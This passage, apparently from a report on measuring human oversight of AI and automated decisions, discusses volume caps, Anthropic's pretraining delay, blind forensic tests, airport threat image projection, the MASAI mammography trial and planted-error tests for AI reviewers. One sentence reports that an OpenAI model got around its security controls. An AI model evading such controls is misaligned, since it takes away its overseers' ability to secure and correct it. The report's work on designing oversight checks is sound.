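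The caps also limit how much Recidiviz can learn. By the rule in *Counting the Bandages*, it would need to see about 300 outputs without a serious error to be confident that fewer than 1% contain one. At 50 meetings a week, that takes six weeks, and ruling out an error rate of one in a thousand would take 60. In phase 3, the 10% of outputs that people review includes every output the automated system flags. If the system flags 10 of 200, people can review only 10 of the 190 it passed, which is where any errors it missed would be.

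Recidiviz enforces the caps itself, although partner agencies are sometimes eager to move faster. Someone still has to judge whether an error is serious or merely annoying, even though Inagaki writes that advancing "isn't a judgment call", and a team under pressure could become more lenient. He does not report error rates or say whether a tool has ever gone back a phase, so the design is promising but unproven. The design also makes officers with 80 to 100 clients wait longer for a tool that could save them time.

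### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work. Amodei said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

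Anthropic halted model training because it lacked adequate safeguards, rather than people to approve a queue of decisions. The company bore the delay and could shorten it by assigning more staff to the missing work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, explains that Anthropic acted without an incident, whereas OpenAI had delayed training in September only after a model got around its security controls.

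Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic had also just sold shares worth $81 billion in a record stock market debut (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), so it now had public shareholders to answer to.

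But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the forecasting model used slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Both assessments could be right, since a six-week delay may erase much of a company's lead while doing little to change when somebody builds a dangerous system. The delay could still be worthwhile if it prevents the theft of a model.

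Only Anthropic enforces the delay and sets the standard for ending it. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders could judge the delay better if Anthropic published what had to improve before January and let independent evaluators confirm the improvement.

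After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout a period of rapid progress would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks, more than the pretraining delay. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would add about two months.

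The two disagree about what else the law should do. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, while Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors could measure computing power more easily than safety, much as they can count slides more easily than missed cancers. But a fixed cap would weaken as companies learned to do more with the same computers, so regulators would have to keep revising it, as they revised the cap on slides when machines began to search them.

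## Planted errors, second readers and blind re-checks

A cap on volume gives reviewers time, but it does not show whether they catch errors. An organisation can estimate the catch rate by planting known errors or having someone else judge the same items. It can then learn that reviewers have stopped noticing mistakes before one of those mistakes hurts somebody. Airports, crime laboratories and cancer screening programmes have used such checks for years.

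### False bombs in real bags

Airport screeners search X-ray images for guns, knives and bombs, but they hardly ever see a bomb. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a pre-recorded X-ray of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners learn whether they caught the fake, and the airport records their hit rate. At many European airports, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum has to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

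Projection should improve detection, because it makes threats less rare and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, cite research supporting both reasons, but they did not compare screeners with and without the system. There is firmer evidence that projection can be used to rank screeners, since those who catch more of the fake threats also do better in a separate certification test.

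Screeners at the airport studied caught 88% of the fakes, but some fakes are easy to recognise as fake. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the altered images, they judged 34% unrealistic. In some, the software had placed an object at an odd angle, so that it seemed to float, or had pushed it through the heel of a shoe. Others showed a scene that made no sense, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. The screeners judged 65% of the images of loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8% of those of packed bags.

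The 88% is therefore probably too high. If screeners caught every unrealistic fake, they caught about 82% of the realistic ones, because (0.88 − 0.34) / 0.66 = 0.82. The true rate for realistic fakes should lie between 82% and 88%, provided that unrealistic fakes are at least as easy to catch. Even 82% might overstate how well screeners would find a carefully hidden bomb. Screeners could also learn to look for floating objects instead of weapons, which would raise the hit rate and make the airport less safe.

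Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend putting more of the fakes in packed bags but keeping some in trays, because screeners might otherwise stop looking at trays closely.

### Houston's invented suspects

Crime laboratories have long tested their analysts, but the analysts usually know which samples are tests. In a 1977 study, American laboratories made more errors on test samples disguised as routine work than on samples they knew were tests. In 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center began disguising its own test samples this way.

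*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a laboratory disguises test cases as real ones. For a drink-driving case, staff in the quality division invent a suspect, with a name from a fake-name website and an address from an online map. They take a real case number from the police records system, buy blood with a known alcohol concentration and seal it in a police kit. For other kinds of evidence, the request for analysis carries the name of a real officer who has agreed to this. Analysts spotted some early fakes because the handwriting was too neat, so the staff now write messily or with their non-dominant hand.

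The laboratory aims for test cases equal to 5% of each section's normal output. By the end of 2018 analysts had completed 901 of these tests, and the laboratory rated every result satisfactory. Analysts recognised 51 of them as tests, or about 6%. To encourage analysts to report their suspicions, the laboratory gives them a gift card for each test they spot, but they pay a dollar if they mistake a real case for a test.

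A perfect score is much stronger evidence of a low error rate in some sections than in others. The last column below gives the highest error rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing no errors.

| Section | Test cases completed | Recognised as tests | Error rate the results cannot rule out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 0.8% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 1.0% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 2.8% |
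| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 | 8% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 11% |
| DNA and body fluids | 16 | 0 | 17% |

A "satisfactory" score also doesn't mean that every requested step was done. In one drugs test case, the form also asked for fingerprint processing. A supervisor was supposed to notice the ticked box, and the analyst was supposed to check that the supervisor had. Both missed it, and the drug analysis went ahead without the fingerprint work. The test exposed a fault in the process, and the laboratory had evidence technicians look for the box too, but the mistake did not lower the score.

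### When "I can't tell" is a passing answer

Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases to judge whether the same gun fired them. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report on 51 disguised cases from Houston. The examiners never matched items from different guns and never ruled out a true match. But they often answered "inconclusive", which the laboratory accepts if the evidence is poor enough to justify it:

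| True answer | Comparisons | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same gun | 386 | 267 | 119 | 0 |
| Different guns | 143 | 37 | 106 | 0 |

The laboratory had made some of the items difficult on purpose, so caution was probably right in many of these answers. Still, if a defendant's gun had not fired the bullet, the examiner would have said so only about one time in four. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* makes a related criticism of a commercial test in which almost half the answers were inconclusive, and says the profession has no criteria for deciding when that answer is a mistake. Anyone who tests human reviewers of AI decisions will face the same question when a reviewer passes a file to a colleague. These files should be counted separately from catches and misses.

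The examiners may also have answered differently when they recognised a test. *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025) analyses the Houston data for this effect. According to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), examiners who realised that a case was a test were 43.5% more likely to call it inconclusive. Other researchers dispute the finding, and the journal has opened an investigation into concerns about the paper. Only 11 examiners took part, and Peter Stout, who runs the laboratory, doubts that the result applies to the roughly 900 examiners nationwide. If the result does hold, recognising a test makes people more likely to give the answer that is safest for them, such as an airport screener flagging a bag or a firearms examiner calling a case inconclusive.

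### What the programme costs

Supplies for Houston's disguised cases cost about $30,000 in 2018, nearly all of it for blood samples, while the laboratory spent about $28,000 on ordinary open tests. Labour costs more than the supplies. Hundl and colleagues think a programme like this needs at least two full-time staff, and analysts also spend time on cases that help no investigation.

The Houston Forensic Science Center has little time to spare for test cases. Its minutes from a January 2026 meeting put the average wait for drug toxicology results at about 280 days, and the firearms backlog had grown during 2025. The center still completed 74 tests in March and April, according to the papers for a later meeting, *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026), but only one was an ordinary firearms test. Because test cases wait in the same queue as real ones, an overloaded section also learns about its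 errors more slowly.

Neuman and colleagues know of few other laboratories that have run such a programme and published the results. Cooperation may be harder to get than money, which is the usual objection. Houston needed access to police records, officers willing to let their names be used, and drugs and guns that the police were about to destroy. It also had to keep invented suspects out of state and national DNA and fingerprint databases. Realistic evidence is also hard to make. Stout told Undark that his staff were still working out how to produce bullets that look as if they had passed through a person and hit a wall.

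A laboratory that already passes its open tests also has little to gain from harder ones, since any failure would help defence lawyers. By contrast, *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that disguised tests can eventually supply the error rates that courts are supposed to consider when deciding whether to admit scientific evidence.

### Looking again at negative smears

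A second reader can look for errors that occur naturally, so nobody has to create them. Besides observing the daily limit on slides, American laboratories must rescreen at least 10% of the cervical smears that a cytotechnologist has called negative. The sample includes randomly chosen smears and smears from women at higher risk.

Rescreening a 10% sample leaves most missed cancers undetected. It is also a slow way to measure one person's work. Suppose a cytotechnologist calls 80 smears negative each day, and one in 200 of those is actually abnormal. A colleague who rescreens eight of them at random would find a miss about once every 25 working days, so collecting 50 misses would take around five years. The colleague also knows that every smear has already been called negative, so they have little reason to expect anything wrong.

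Breast screening programmes in many countries have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that in Germany the two read independently, and a consensus conference or an arbitrator may settle the result. If each radiologist missed 20% of cancers, and their misses were unrelated, the pair would miss only 4%. But *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70 to 72% for the German programme. Some tumours grow between appointments and don't show on the earlier mammogram, and two people trained in the same way tend to overlook the same faint ones.

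Double reading takes a lot of skilled readers' time, and several countries no longer have enough breast radiologists to continue it, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. That shortage led researchers in Sweden to test whether AI could take over part of the work.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to either ordinary double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

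*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The workload and cancer detection figures come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises.

| | AI support | Double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44.2% lower | – |
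| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment, or within two years of a woman's last one. They are the best available count of what screening missed. Before seeing the results, the researchers decided to accept the AI method if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers, about one extra case per 2,800 women. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore narrowly met its standard, but a small increase in missed cancers remains possible.

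This is the strongest case so far for cutting a human step without loss, but proving it took conditions that many offices cannot match. The most important is that a missed breast cancer is usually found later, when the woman notices a lump and a doctor diagnoses it, so researchers can count it. A wrongly refused benefit claim may never be discovered. Random assignment also made the two groups of women alike, whereas users of Claude Code, for example, chose for themselves whether to approve an agent's actions by hand. Finally, the trial was very large. With a tenth as many women, it would have had fewer than 20 interval cancers to count and could not have ruled out a doubling.

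MASAI removed a reader and added AI marks at the same time, so it does not show that one unaided radiologist is as good as two. It also does not show that radiologists can safely read faster. Gommers hopes they will use the time saved for other clinical work, AJMC reports, but a hospital could instead give each of them more mammograms per hour, which the trial did not test.

Some of the gain may also be less valuable than it looks. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have surfaced later, so finding them early may have helped, but some might never have caused harm.

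Updating the AI software also changes which women get a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version that MASAI used with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. These results are mostly reassuring, but a hospital cannot repeat a trial of 106,000 women after every update, so it would have to keep counting interval cancers instead.

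### Four experts and one wrong fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image to the FBI. An FBI computer searched the prints of tens of millions of people and returned 20 candidates. An FBI examiner decided that the print belonged to one of them, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, and the head of their unit agreed.

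In April the Spanish police told the FBI that their own comparison was negative. The FBI stood by its examiners, and agents arrested Mayfield in May. A court-appointed expert also examined the print and said it was Mayfield's. That same day, Spanish police announced that they had matched it to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody. The FBI apologised, and the government later paid him $2 million.

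Four experts agreed that the blurred print was Mayfield's, but their judgements were not independent. The search of a huge database had found someone whose print was unusually similar, as a facial recognition search can, so the same resemblance could mislead all four. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the first examiner had also begun to see details in the blurred print that came from Mayfield's clear one. The second examiner knew the first one's conclusion before starting.

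The Spanish police checked independently and caught the error, but the FBI explained their answer away. A second opinion is of little use unless someone has a duty to stop and resolve the disagreement.

In an ordinary firearms case at the Houston laboratory, the verifier can read the first examiner's notes and conclusions. The laboratory hid them in 40 cases, and in eight of those the two examiners reached different conclusions. They settled all eight by discussion, without a third examiner. Hundl and colleagues do not say how often verifiers disagree when they can see the notes, and the examiners knew they were taking part in a blind verification. Even so, one in five is a lot of disagreement for a laboratory with a perfect score on its tests, and much of it might never have come up if the notes had been visible.

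Each checker may also do less because someone else is checking. That could explain why a supervisor and an analyst in Houston both missed the ticked box, though they may just have been unlucky. If so, adding a third person to look for the box could make all three less careful. An organisation can test for this by planting some errors that only one checker sees and others that every checker sees, then comparing the catch rates.

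### Fifty planted errors in the benefits office

The invented benefits office could apply all this to the people who review its AI system's decisions. Suppose it plants 50 wrong decisions among the real ones over several weeks, and the reviewers catch 35. The catch rate is 70%, but another 50 errors would probably have given a slightly different figure. If *p* is the share caught and *n* the number planted, a standard formula for the 95% interval is

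(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

| Planted | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 35 | 56% to 81% |
| 200 | 140 | 63% to 76% |
| 800 | 560 | 67% to 73% |

Fifty planted errors are enough to detect a large fall in the catch rate. If the rate falls from 80% to 40%, reviewers will catch about 20 of the next 50 instead of 40, too large a drop to attribute to chance. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60%, the office would need to plant about 350 errors before and 350 after. At six minutes per file, 50 planted errors take five hours of review time, and 700 take 70 hours.

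The office can also estimate how many real errors get through. If reviewers stopped 105 real errors in the same weeks, a catch rate of 70% implies that there were about 150 and 45 took effect. With the interval from the first row, the number that took effect could be from about 25 to 82.

The office must also count how often reviewers reject correct decisions, because someone who rejected every file would catch all 50 planted errors. It needs a reliable way to withdraw any planted error that a reviewer misses, so that no claimant receives a refusal invented for the test. Likewise, a software company that tests its human or AI reviewers with planted bugs must make sure the bugs never reach customers.

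### Who should run the test

Houston's quality division reports to senior management, not to the sections it tests. The benefits office should follow that example, because a manager who has to clear the queue would be tempted to plant easy errors or warn the staff. Mitchell and colleagues say that reviewers, likewise, should not benefit when the AI's output is approved. The tests should also be compulsory, unlike the optional safeguards in Axon's Draft One.

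Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed error with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that employers could use the results for workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without doing better work. A reviewer who fears dismissal over one missed error will hunt for planted errors and hurry through everything else. One miss is also poor evidence about a reviewer, since someone who catches 90% of errors will miss at least one out of ten planted errors about 65% of the time. The office would do better to look first at the whole team's results and its caseload on days when the catch rate fell.

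The greatest risk is that the planted errors differ from the real ones. Staff who make up errors will tend to think of obvious ones, such as a wrong date of birth, while the AI system may misread irregular income in a way that looks plausible. The office might then measure a catch rate of 90% on planted errors when reviewers catch only 30% of the real ones.

Blind re-checks can correct for this. An experienced colleague takes a random sample of finished files and decides each case again without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. If the AI errs in 5% of cases and reviewers catch 70% of those errors, about 1.6% of the approved files are still wrong. Re-checking 300 of them would take 30 hours and find four or five errors, if the colleague misses none. That is too few to measure the catch rate precisely, but they are real errors that got past a reviewer, so the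 office can change the names in those files and plant them in the next round of tests.
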